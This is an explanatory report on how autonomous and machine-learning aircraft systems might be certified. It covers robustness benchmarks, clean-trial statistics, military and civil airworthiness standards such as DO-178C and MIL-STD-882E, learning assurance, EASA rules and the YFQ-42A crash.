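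Xu, who designed the helicopter landing protocol with Costello, argued in a talk that certification must shift from having peers judge an operator's knowledge and experience to taking a complex algorithmic system apart and testing it. According to Xu, any useful certification would have to include abnormal conditions, which regulators would first need to define objectively. A check ride built around ordinary flying would miss the situations in which a commanding officer most needs to trust the pilot.

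### Passing a test and failing a slight variation of it

Pilots can also fail after passing a test. The aviators who had fatal accidents in unprepared landing zones had all qualified. But learned components can fail after a change roughly as minor as raising a pilot's seat by an inch. An examiner would be very surprised if that change left a pilot who had landed well the day before unable to land.

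The clearest recent measurements come from robot arms run by software that has learned to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) uses matched pairs of trials on household tasks, with the same starting scene in both and one change in the second. A robot succeeded in 59 of 80 trials with the camera in its normal position. Rotating the camera turned 4 of those 59 successes into failures at the mildest of three levels, 21 at the middle level and 18 at the strongest, so a larger rotation did not always cause more failures. Changing the lighting mattered much less. The strongest change turned 10 successes into failures but also turned 8 failures into successes.

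Other experiments found even larger drops. In *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), one robot model completed 68.2 percent of 1,000 cases with the original camera view, but only 36.0 percent when the experimenters moved the camera by a quarter of the full test shift before the robot started. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a model's success rate fell by 78.8 percentage points, to 9.8 percent, when only the camera's position changed. Its success rate did not fall when the experimenters reworded its instructions, so a tester who had varied only the wording would have thought the model very robust.

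*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) shows that licensing the top scorer on a standard exam can mean choosing the wrong machine. The model with the best average on the unchanged tasks fell to 73.91 percent when conditions varied, and to 40.22 percent under camera changes. Another model ranked below several competitors on the unchanged tasks but did best under variation, at 85.31 percent.

Hardware changes that don't affect the camera can also cause problems. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) kept the tasks fixed and altered the robot's hardware in eleven ways, such as a bumped camera, a drifting calibration or worn gripper pads. It tested nine models, and training on altered images did not help them handle faults that left the images unchanged. Maintainers routinely replace aircraft sensors and recalibrate controls, so a test team would want to know how the software handles the small differences this creates between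 airframes.

These were manipulation tasks with general-purpose robot models, and the benchmarks were designed to find weaknesses. An aircraft developer would mount the cameras more rigidly, add other sensors and test for the known problems. An airworthiness official cannot use the results to estimate how often a learned landing system would fail. But the results do show that a model can score well in one set of conditions and badly after changes that a person would hardly notice.

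### Thousands of trials and identical copies

Testers can examine a machine more thoroughly than any squadron could examine a pilot. They can test it thousands of times, particularly in simulation, without tiring it or teaching it the answers, and they can include conditions such as a tilted camera, dust or a truck on the landing spot.

The other advantage is that a test result applies to every identical copy of the software. When the Navy tests one version of a landing program, it learns about every helicopter that runs that version on equivalent hardware, whereas qualifying one aircraft commander provides no direct evidence about the next candidate. Rivera and Dietrich (2020), in *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems*, add that software does not repeat a mistake once engineers have fixed it.

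Identical copies also share their faults. Suppose 100 aircraft must land on the same day, and each has a 1 percent chance of misjudging the ground and crashing. The expected loss is one aircraft, whether pilots or software are flying. If 100 pilots make their mistakes independently, the chance of losing ten or more aircraft is less than one in ten million. But if the software always misjudges the ground in a particular kind of light, and there is a 1 percent chance of that light on the day, the service has a 1 percent chance of losing all 100. An enemy who discovered the fault might be able to produce that light.

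Pilots share instructors, manuals and habits, so their errors are not fully independent, but those errors still vary much more than the errors of identical programs.

Fixing a learned program can be slow and expensive. Rivera and Dietrich describe how developers intend to "freeze" a version of the program, test it and submit it for certification. Any later change means certifying the software again, which they say often takes years and millions of dollars. Until then, the aircraft keep flying with the known mistake. A fix can also introduce new mistakes, and an overall score can hide them. *LIBERO-MAX* includes an example of this effect, though the change was to the camera and not to the software. One model's success rate was 72.5 percent with the original view and 72.6 percent when the view shifted midway through the task. Yet 66 cases had gone from success to failure, and 67 the other way.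 If an update to a landing program had the same effect, the new version would score about the same as the old one but crash in some landings that the old one had completed safely.

### How many clean trials are enough

Testers can calculate what a run of successes proves, if they are willing to make some assumptions. Let *p* be the chance that the software fails in a single trial. The chance that it succeeds in one trial is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it succeeds in *n* independent trials in a row is:

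(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A long clean run is unlikely if *p* is large. The testers therefore choose a confidence level *C*, such as 95 percent, and ask for enough trials that software with a failure rate of *p* would have at most a 1 − *C* chance of getting through them all:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(1 − *C*). Both logarithms are negative, so dividing by ln(1 − *p*) reverses the inequality:

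*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, testers need 299 trials without a failure, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) is 298.1. When the failure rate *p* is small, the number of trials needed at this confidence level is about 3 divided by *p*.

| Clean trials in a row | Failure rate they rule out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | About 45% or more |
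| 17 | About 16% or more |
| 29 | 10% or more |
| 299 | 1% or more |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more |
| About 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) or more |

Five clean sorties are consistent with software that fails on four flights in ten. The second row of the table matches the 17 training events in which a Navy helicopter pilot practises landing in unprepared clearings. If the pilot's record were the only evidence, 17 good landings would be consistent with a failure rate of nearly one in six. A qualification board also knows how earlier pilots with the same training have turned out, so nobody on it believes the pilot is that dangerous, but a new kind of machine has no predecessors to judge it by.

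Testers can treat each flight hour as a trial. To show at 95 percent confidence that the accident rate is below 1 in 100,000 flight hours, they need about 300,000 hours without an accident. One aircraft flying day and night would take 34 years to log those hours, and a hundred aircraft flying 300 hours a year each would take ten years.

Car makers face the same problem with larger numbers. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) found that autonomous cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Even under aggressive assumptions, the test fleets of the time would have needed tens or hundreds of years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence.

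A test that requires a perfect run can also reject good software. If the true failure rate is 0.5 percent, half the 1 percent limit, the software has only about a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Testers can allow one failure by planning a test of 473 trials instead of 299, but they must decide this beforehand. If they extend the test only after seeing a failure, or let the developer try again, the stated confidence no longer holds. If ten unrelated versions each fail 1 percent of the time, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will pass the 299-trial test by luck.

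### When the formula stops working

The calculation is valid only if every trial has the same chance of failure and no trial's result affects another's. Simulated trials can easily break the second condition. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, running it 1,000 times in an identical simulation produces the same result 1,000 times. The trials count separately only if the testers draw new conditions for each. Small changes to the wind may not be enough if all the trials use the same field, because a fault in how the software reads that field would appear in every trial or in none.

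Testers must also choose conditions in the proportions that the aircraft will meet in service. Suppose a helicopter completes 299 clean landings on grass, but 5 percent of its missions in service are in dust, where it fails half the time. Dust alone will cause failures in 2.5 percent of all missions. The test ruled out a failure rate of 1 percent only for landings on grass.

A test team could fix this example by adding dust. London and Danks argue in *Regulating Autonomous Systems* that the difficulty is more basic, because people build autonomous systems almost by definition for situations they cannot specify in advance. A team therefore cannot test a representative sample of those situations. The Department of Defense's guidebook also warns that black-box components, whose inner workings testers cannot follow, perform in unknown ways in untested scenarios. The sensible course is to report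 the number with the conditions tested, so that an official reads "below 1 percent on grass, by day, in winds under 20 knots" rather than "below 1 percent".

Software changes also invalidate the calculation, because the earlier trials tested a different version of the program and the update may have changed the failure rate. Engineers may have good reasons to carry some of the evidence over, for example if they changed only the radio, but those reasons come from examining the design. The count of failed landings is also only as accurate as the independent measurements used to identify them.

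Pilots do not meet these conditions either, because they learn from one flight to the next and tire during a long day. But the services do not normally use this formula to decide which pilots to trust.

### Accident rates in crewed aircraft

The most obvious benchmark for an autonomous fighter is the accident record of crewed ones. The US services publish rates for "Class A" mishaps, the most serious category, which covers accidents that kill someone, leave someone permanently and totally disabled, destroy an aircraft or cost at least $2.5 million.

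Air Force Times (2024) reported a rate of about 1.18 per 100,000 flying hours for the Air Force's crewed aircraft in fiscal year 2023, and 2.91 for its uncrewed ones. The crewed figure covers transports and tankers as well as fighters. Fighters probably do worse than average, because they manoeuvre harder and many have only one engine.

Published accident rates vary with what the services count. A table in Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to the Department of Defense gives the Air Force's rate for crewed aircraft in the same year as 1.79. The table includes accidents in ground operations, which probably accounts for most of the difference. Across all the services, the table's rate rose from 1.30 in 2020 to 2.02 in the first ten months of fiscal year 2024.

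Since then, the trend has differed between services. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy’s Critical Flight Mishap Rate Highest In 11 Years* (2025) counted 11 Class A flight mishaps in the Navy that year. But the Air Force had its fewest in a decade in 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*. By late May 2026, the Air Force's preliminary rate was the lowest of the decade.

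The Air Force would need about 254,000 flight hours without a Class A mishap to show, at 95 percent confidence, that an autonomous aircraft has a lower mishap rate than the crewed fleet's 1.18 per 100,000 hours. One mishap would raise the requirement to about 402,000 hours. An aircraft exactly as safe as the crewed fleet would have about three mishaps in the first 254,000 hours, so only a considerably safer one would be likely to pass.

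By comparison, the Navy lets a pilot become an aircraft commander with 500 flight hours. Taken alone, 500 hours without an accident rule out only accident rates above about 600 per 100,000 hours, about 300 times the rate for all the services in Warren's table. The Navy can accept such a short record because its pilots as a group have flown far more hours, and it has reason to think the next pilot will resemble them. An autonomous aircraft could eventually build a record comparable to the group's, and quickly if hundreds of copies were flying, but only after somebody had approved it to fly.

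Even if autonomous and piloted aircraft had similar accident rates, a commander would still have questions. A Class A mishap may result from an engine failure that no pilot could have prevented, so the rate measures the whole aircraft rather than the quality of the pilot's or software's decisions. Comparing those decisions would mean counting only the accidents in which a decision mattered, which would leave fewer events and a less certain rate. A commander could also learn little from the rates about combat, which collaborative combat aircraft are meant for. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* reported that the Air Force had lost 14 aircraft so far in 2026, partly because of the war in Iran, while it had counted 11 accidents.

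### Measuring improvement during development

Development teams rarely have a finished system to test 299 times. They fly, find failures, fix them and fly again. For this stage, the Department of Defense recommends growth curves, which plot failures against time to estimate how fast a system is improving. A team might count major failures, losses of control or incorrect decisions. The curve can show that development is falling behind, or help predict when the system will be good enough.

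One common form is a power law:

*N*(*t*) = *λtᵝ*

Here *N*(*t*) is the expected number of failures after *t* hours of testing, *λ* sets the scale, and *β* describes the trend. If *β* is 1, failures arrive at a steady rate. Below 1, they become less frequent as the team fixes faults, and above 1 they become more frequent. The failure rate at any moment is the slope of the curve:

*r*(*t*) = *λβtᵝ⁻¹*

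If *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, the expected number of failures is the square root of the hours flown, or 10 by 100 hours. The average over that period is 0.1 failures an hour, but the rate at 100 hours is 0.5 divided by 10, or 0.05 an hour, because most of the failures came early. By 400 hours the expected total is 20 and the rate has halved to 0.025. The rate doesn't halve again until 1,600 hours, because each halving requires four times the total hours flown.

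The estimate of *β* is imprecise when there have been few failures. With ten failures, its standard error is about a third of its value, so if a team calculates 0.5, the true value could easily be 0.34 or 0.66. Projecting the curve from 100 hours to 10,000 would then give a failure rate anywhere from about 0.0016 to 0.014 an hour, a ninefold range.

The Department lists other mistakes, such as choosing an unsuitable model or ignoring its assumptions, and notes that most growth models do not account for changes in the environment. If a team moves its helicopter from open fields to city streets, failures may jump even though the software has improved. If it keeps flying easy routes, the curve will flatten and look like progress. The power law also describes gradual improvement, but retraining a neural network can change its behaviour everywhere at once and may bring back a failure the team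 thought it had removed, so the curve may not fit.

A growth curve describes software that the team keeps changing. The team can use the curve to judge when to freeze a version, but it then has to start counting clean trials from zero, because a clean run counts only if nobody changes the software during it.

A team also cannot simply keep fixing faults until the aircraft is as safe as a crewed one. If the curve in the example continued unchanged and every failure were serious, the rate would fall to one failure per 100,000 hours only after 2.5 billion hours of testing and 50,000 failures.

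## Checking the hardware and software

No programme can fly enough hours to show that an autonomous aircraft is as safe as a crewed one, so airworthiness engineers get most of their confidence from how its parts were designed and built. The worse the consequences of a part failing, the more evidence they want about how the developer specified, built and tested it.

The few lines of code that determine whether the helicopter in the Navy's landing task may start its descent can illustrate this process. Suppose programmers wrote those lines by hand, and the helicopter may descend if it has enough engine power and either its camera or its laser scanner detects a clear landing zone.

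### From a failure to a level of rigour

Safety engineers begin with a hazard analysis, listing the ways each function could fail and judging the effect on the aircraft and on people. If the helicopter rejects a good landing zone when deciding whether to descend, it flies back to its reset point and loses a few minutes, but if it accepts a bad one, it may roll over with troops on board. The worst outcome sets the design assurance level, which runs from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety.

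For large civil aeroplanes, engineers usually work to a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by flying would take about three billion hours without a failure. Designers can show by calculation that physical parts come close to the limit if they install duplicates, because two pumps that fail at random rarely fail together. But two copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so engineers don't calculate a failure rate for software. Instead, the safety level assigned to the software determines how carefully people must develop it.

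DO-178C sets out what that care involves. RTCA, an American standards body, published it in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the same standard as ED-12C. The standard lists objectives that the developer must show have been met, for example that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. The level determines how many objectives apply and how many of them need a check by someone other than the person who did the work.

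| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Needing an independent check | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

The biggest step up is from level D to level C. At level D, developers test the software against its high-level requirements, and the standard requires very few checks of the code itself. At level C, they must also write detailed requirements, then review and test the code against them. Level A adds only two objectives to level B, but many more of the checks must be independent.

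At the higher levels, the objectives require engineers to break each system requirement into software requirements, break those into detailed ones, and link every piece of code to the detailed requirement it carries out. Engineers check the links in both directions to find requirements that nobody has implemented and code that isn't linked to any requirement, which might make the aircraft do something nobody asked for.

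### Four tests instead of eight

Developers write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised, which engineers call structural coverage. The descent decision is small enough to work through. Let *P* stand for enough power, *C* for a clear report from the camera and *L* for a clear report from the laser scanner:

descend = *P* ∧ (*C* ∨ *L*)

The symbol ∨ means "or". Three conditions that can each be true or false give 2³, or eight, combinations. Level A requires only enough tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, and four will do it:

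| Test | Power | Camera | Laser | Descend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the power, tests 1 and 3 only in the camera, and tests 3 and 4 only in the laser. The outcome changes within each pair. Showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own is called "modified condition/decision coverage". For a decision with *n* separate conditions, it takes at least *n* + 1 tests, so 20 conditions need about 21 tests, even though they have more than a million possible combinations. The 11 hypothetical landing zones that Costello and Xu ran through their ten-condition model happen to form such a minimum set, though Costello and Xu were checking a logical model, not flight code.

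The lower levels would let more mistakes through. At level B, the decision has to come out true once and false once, so tests 1 and 2 are enough. A program that ignored the laser scanner would pass both, and only test 4 would catch it. At level C, test 1 is enough, because it runs the line of code.

Even level A coverage does not prove that the code is right. Suppose the programmer misread the requirement and wrote "camera or laser, but not both". That program gives the correct answer in all four tests and achieves full coverage, but it prevents the aircraft from landing when both sensors show that the zone is clear. Coverage is better at finding code that no requirements-based test has reached. Such code means that the tests missed a requirement, nobody wrote the requirement down, or the code should not be there.

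### The chip underneath

DO-254, which dates from 2000, is the counterpart to DO-178C for complex electronics. It matters most for custom chips and programmable ones, whose logic engineers write in a language much like code. A device counts as simple under the standard, and needs less paperwork, if engineers can test it in every foreseeable condition. Such testing quickly becomes impossible as circuits grow. A circuit with 64 inputs has 2⁶⁴ input combinations, and a rig that tried a billion a second would need about 585 years to test them all.

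Developers of complex devices follow a process much like the one for software, from requirements through design to verification, with links between the stages. The level determines which records the developer must keep and how independent the checks must be, but DO-254 has no table of objectives to count like the one in DO-178C. At levels A and B, DO-254 requires extra analysis, such as tracing each path by which a circuit fault could make the function fail dangerously.

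### What the armed services add

A US military programme may use all of this evidence, but its airworthiness officials start from MIL-HDBK-516C, a 2014 Defense Department handbook that lists airworthiness criteria for crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The criteria are grouped by subject, including structures, propulsion, flight technology, crew systems, system safety, and computer systems and software. Officials and the programme decide which criteria apply to the aircraft, and agree a standard and a method of showing compliance for each. The result is the certification basis, and the technical experts who sign portions of a flight clearance look for evidence that the aircraft meets it.

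The handbook is guidance meant to be tailored, so a programme can remove criteria that do not fit. Some of the criteria for crew systems do not apply to an aircraft with nobody on board. But some of those exist because a pilot has to see a warning and act on it, and someone or something must still act on it. Unless the programme writes a replacement criterion for the software, the certification basis will not cover the response to those warnings.

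MIL-STD-882E, the Defense Department's system safety standard, comes closer to the problem of autonomy. Like the civil approach, it grades the severity of a mishap, but it combines that with how much control the software has. The two together give a software criticality index from 1 to 5:

| Control the software has | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: it acts, and nothing can intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
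| Semi-autonomous: it acts, but a safeguard or a person has time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: its commands need another party to complete them, with independent protection against each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: it informs somebody's decision | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2, they do not have to analyse the code, and at index 3, they do not have to analyse the design either. At index 4, they only have to run the safety tests, and index 5 requires nothing further.

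If the helicopter's software only advised a pilot that a landing zone looked safe, it would be classed as influential, and the possibility of a fatal crash would put it at index 3. If the same software flew the landing itself, it would be at index 1, even though the possible crash was no worse. Adding a safeguard with time to intervene would not change the index, because a catastrophic outcome gives index 1 in each of the top two rows.

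The loss of an uncrewed aircraft can also fall in the top severity category. Under the 2012 text, a loss of $10 million or more is catastrophic even if nobody is hurt, and a jet-powered combat drone can easily cost more than that.

Unlike DO-178C, the military standard also lets a senior official accept the risk of leaving out required work. A programme that omits the work required at index 1 must record the contribution to risk as high. For the less critical indices, the recorded risk falls from serious to medium to low. A service could therefore fly software that has not been fully analysed if an official with enough authority agrees.

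### Where a learned component breaks the chain

So far the camera's report of a clear zone has been a simple yes or no. In practice, it would probably come from a neural network trained on thousands of pictures that people had labelled "clear" or "obstructed". Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why the usual chain of evidence does not extend to such a network.

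The first problem is writing the requirements. Engineers can write "the software shall detect obstructions that would prevent a safe landing", but they cannot break that down into detailed statements about pixels, which is why they need a neural network. The training pictures serve as the detailed specification instead. A wrongly labelled picture is therefore an error in the specification, and if no picture shows a particular kind of bush, the specification is missing a requirement for it.

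Traceability is also lost, because the network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and no engineer can point to the weight that recognises tree stumps. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) similarly states that the behaviour of software that learns from data may be difficult to describe fully by passing requirements down from the system to its parts.

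Coverage can still be measured, but the result means very little. Suppose an artificial neuron calculates 0.8*x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂ from two inputs. One test runs the whole calculation. If training had produced +0.5 instead of −0.5, the neuron would behave quite differently, but the same test would run the same code and give an identical coverage report. A full network is a very large number of such sums. Every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note, a single test case can achieve 100 percent coverage.

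A network's behavior can also change after training. Developers train it on powerful computers, then move it to a small computer on the aircraft, often after rounding its weights to save memory. The rounded copy may classify a zone as obstructed when the original narrowly classified it as clear, or the reverse.

Bezzecchi and colleagues say that a trained network is neither random nor unpredictable, because it responds consistently to similar inputs. That is fair, but the developer still has to find out what counts as "similar" for a particular network. In the robot-arm experiments, a tilted camera was enough to turn successes into failures. None of the older standards has a step for finding this out. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, written by a committee that certification specialists set up to fill the gap, reviews those standards and explains why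 they cannot be reliably used for AI.

### Learning assurance

The proposed remedy is "learning assurance", a planned set of activities meant to give enough confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V that runs down the left side from requirements to code and up the right side through testing. Learning assurance adds a second V for the learned component, so the diagram becomes a W.

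In outline, system engineers would do the usual hazard analysis for the landing camera and set a requirement, such as the share of obstructed zones the network must detect. They would also define its operating conditions, such as daylight, no snow and a height of 50 to 200 feet. Engineers would then treat the network and the processing of its inputs and outputs as a single unit, called a "machine learning constituent".

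The team then collects pictures that cover those conditions, checks the labels and divides the pictures into three sets. It uses one set to train the network, another to compare versions during development, and the last to test the finished network. The test pictures have to stay out of training, or the test won't measure how well the network handles new pictures. The developer also records how it produced each version, from the raw pictures to the final weights, so that an auditor can trace a strange result to its source.

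EASA wants developers to put a limit on how much worse the network might do on new inputs than it did in testing. One standard limit comes from a result in statistics called Hoeffding's inequality. If a network gets a certain share of *n* independent test pictures wrong, then with confidence 1 − *δ*:

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*)

With 10,000 pictures and 95 percent confidence, the last term is about 1.2 percentage points. A network that got 1 percent of the pictures wrong would have a true error rate below about 2.2 percent. Shrinking the last term to 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.5 million pictures.

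As with clean trials, the limit holds only if the pictures are independent and match the conditions in service. A camera that takes 30 frames a second collects 10,000 pictures in under six minutes, but nearly all of them would show the same field.

Once the network passes, the remaining half of the W uses familiar methods. Programmers implement the network under DO-178C, or engineers build it into hardware under DO-254. They then have to show that the version on the aircraft behaves like the trained one, which they can only do once it is running in the larger system. After that, testing continues as it would for any other equipment.

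The process replaces vague worries about data with records that someone can inspect, but it does not restore the ability to trace requirements to code. For example, an inspector can confirm that the developer looked for pictures of bushes in every season, but can't find the part of the network that recognises a bush.

### A standard that is nearly finished

Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing this process into a standard, which will be called both ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, reported that the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. The committee missed that date, and its page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Examples of how to apply the standard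 should follow in June 2027.

The first issue will cover only networks that learn offline from labelled examples and do not change in flight, and developers may not use it for anything above level C. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, in a later issue. That omission matters for combat aircraft because researchers have used reinforcement learning to train software for dogfighting.

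The cap at level C matters even more, because a network whose mistake could roll a helicopter over belongs at level A, and the committee has not agreed what evidence would be enough at levels A or B. A designer can try to keep the network's level down by surrounding it with conventional equipment, including a trusted monitor that takes over near a limit (run-time assurance), but has to show that this protection works. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will not lower the level just because the network is part of a larger system.

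At level C, DO-178C requires tests that run every statement in the code, but a single image may be enough to do that for a neural network. Confidence under the draft standard therefore has to come from the data and from measured performance. SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". They also treat the supporting hardware, such as sensors and graphics processors, as parts that fail at random. That approach suits a sensor that wears out, but a design error in a graphics processor would be present in every copy.

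The FAA has doubts about the emphasis on process and would rather evaluate the finished network. It wants developers to measure things such as the expected error, the confidence in each output, and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. The FAA has a good case. A careful process is persuasive for ordinary code partly because it produces requirements and code that people can read. An inspector has less to read with a neural network, so certification has to rely more on measurements of the finished product.

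The FAA has already agreed on a way to approve one learned component. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, and chose it because so little could go wrong. The network is at level D, and the pilot can ignore its recommendations. Collins supplied a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results, and the FAA accepted these as a method of compliance. The FAA made no concessions for the network being a small part of a larger program, but recommending an altitude is much less safety-critical than landing an aircraft.

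### Europe's rules

EASA is writing rules as well as guidance. It grades AI by how independently it operates. Level 1 assists a person, level 2 works with a person and may act under their oversight, and level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time. These levels are separate from the design assurance levels, so a system has both an EASA AI level and a design assurance level.

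In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, which cover levels 1 and 2. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* says the rules cover systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled data, and that EASA intends to add reinforcement learning and generative AI later. Comments closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that EASA had not yet published its responses, and that a further proposal would apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

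Guidance for Level 3, the level for aircraft acting without a pilot, is still in draft. In June, EASA (2026) released a concept paper that covers Level 3 for the first time, along with reinforcement learning, and took comments until 12 August.

None of this binds an air force. The EU's AI Act, which prompted EASA's proposal, also excludes systems made exclusively for military use. Military authorities may adopt the civil rules, as many have adopted DO-178C, but they first need to know where those rules don't suit military aircraft.

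### A camera that guides a refuelling boom

Capdevila Llompart looked for those places by taking a military system through the civil process on paper. The system uses a camera and neural network for air-to-air refuelling by the boom method, in which an operator on the tanker steers a rigid telescopic tube into an intake on the receiving aircraft. Officials and engineers at the naval certification summit discussed a different method, which uses a hose and basket.

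The analysis follows the order an applicant would. It describes how the crew would use the system, then sets out its architecture and how the work is divided between its parts. It then assesses what would happen if each function failed and assigns assurance levels. Next, it sets requirements for the part of the system that perceives the receiving aircraft, and lower-level requirements for the neural network that does the detecting.

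The case suits a certification study because so much of the task is geometry, involving the boom's pitch, its yaw and the distance to the intake. If a boom is 15 metres long, an error of one degree moves its tip by about 26 centimetres. Engineers who know how far off the tip can be and still enter the intake can calculate how much error to allow the network, and then test for it. A requirement to "find the intake to within so many centimetres, in this light and at this range" is much better than one to "recognise a safe landing zone".

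The requirements still stop at the network's output, since nobody can specify which pixels make up an intake. The severity of an error also depends on how the crew uses that output. If the system only displays a position on a screen, an experienced operator may notice that it is wrong. If the system steers the boom itself, the same error could drive the tube into the receiver's canopy. Assuming that such a strike could kill the pilot, switching from display to steering would by itself move the software from a software criticality index of 3 to 1 under MIL-STD-882E.

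Capdevila Llompart also compared NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI with the European Union's checklist for trustworthy AI, to see how far meeting one would satisfy the other. The study then analyses the gaps and proposes a NATO standardisation agreement. That is probably the right place to address them, because NATO's existing code for uncrewed aircraft doesn't cover unpredictable flight.

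### Giving a system a score

Another approach is to reduce all the evidence to a single number. Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, tried this on Air Sight, an experimental system that identifies military and civilian vehicles from a surveillance aircraft. They rated it at design assurance level D and gave it an EASA autonomy rating of 2A, which means it works under human oversight. They also put it in the highest of three complexity classes because it uses a neural network.

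The scheme keeps DO-178C for the ordinary software and adds a layer of checks for the learned component and another for the people who use it. Automated tools look for problems such as missing data and changes in the kind of pictures the system receives. People review the documents and the usability. Each activity gets a score out of 100, and the scheme combines them with weights:

| Process | Score | Weight | Contribution |
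|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 78.2 | 0.30 | 23.5 |
| Verification and validation | 90.0 | 0.35 | 31.5 |
| Quality assurance | 52.5 | 0.20 | 10.5 |
| Configuration management | 61.5 | 0.15 | 9.2 |
| Total | | | 74.7 |

A total between 70 and 80 counts as "moderate assurance", and Sridhar and colleagues conclude that Air Sight meets the criteria for level D.

The scheme's weak point is that it averages scores. Quality assurance scored 52.5, which is "insufficient" on the scheme's scale because it is below 60. Users had difficulty interpreting the system's decisions in fast-changing scenes, and monitoring showed that it was encountering vehicles and conditions missing from its training data. The good test results offset this in the total. Even if quality assurance had scored zero, the total would have been 64.2, which is "limited" but not "insufficient". Under DO-178C, by contrast, an applicant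 must satisfy every applicable objective and cannot offset a missing one by doing very well on another.

The scores for individual activities also need scrutiny. Sridhar and colleagues tested robustness by adding random noise to the pictures. With the noise, the system's precision was 79 percent and its recall was 75 percent, so about a fifth of its detections were wrong and it missed a quarter of what it should have found. The researchers judged the loss of performance minimal, and robustness testing scored 92 out of 100.

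That might be acceptable at level D, which means only that a failure would have a minor effect on the aircraft. But Air Sight distinguishes military from civilian vehicles, and Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that its output may influence tactical decisions. A wrong label might get the people in the vehicle killed without affecting the aircraft carrying the camera. If officials treated that as a catastrophic mishap, MIL-STD-882E would put even an advisory system at index 3, which requires an analysis of its requirements and architecture as well as safety tests.

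The scheme is more useful as a summary of where the evidence is thin. An official who saw the four scores separately, rather than only their total, would know to ask about monitoring and usability first. Sridhar and colleagues also set conditions for recertifying the system, including a shift of more than 30 percent in the data. These conditions are relevant to how a military service approves software changes after an aircraft enters use.

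### The YFQ-42A crash

The most public crash of an autonomous combat aircraft happened on 6 April 2026, when a YFQ-42A came down shortly after taking off from an airport in the California desert. The YFQ-42A was one of two types of collaborative combat aircraft that the US Air Force was testing. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), a statement from the manufacturer, General Atomics, attributed the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity.

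The autopilot is part of the flight autonomy, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* describes as separate from the mission autonomy, the "AI pilot" that Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are developing for the programme. The president of General Atomics' aircraft company told Aviation Week that the fault came from a new high-performance autopilot designed for this prototype (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*).

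Navy examiners question new helicopter pilots about weight and centre of gravity, which are among the most routine calculations in flying. An autopilot needs both figures to calculate how far to move the controls. If the centre of gravity is further back than the value the autopilot uses, the nose will usually respond more sharply than calculated, and just after take-off there is very little height in which to recover.

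General Atomics did not say how the miscalculation arose. If the requirement was right and the code was wrong, the tests and reviews in DO-178C are meant to catch the error. If the requirement contained the wrong formula, or left out a way of loading the aircraft, the code could match its requirements with full test coverage and still crash the aircraft. DO-178C mostly checks software against its requirements, so engineers have to establish by other means that those requirements describe the real aircraft. With a new design, they have less experience to go on.

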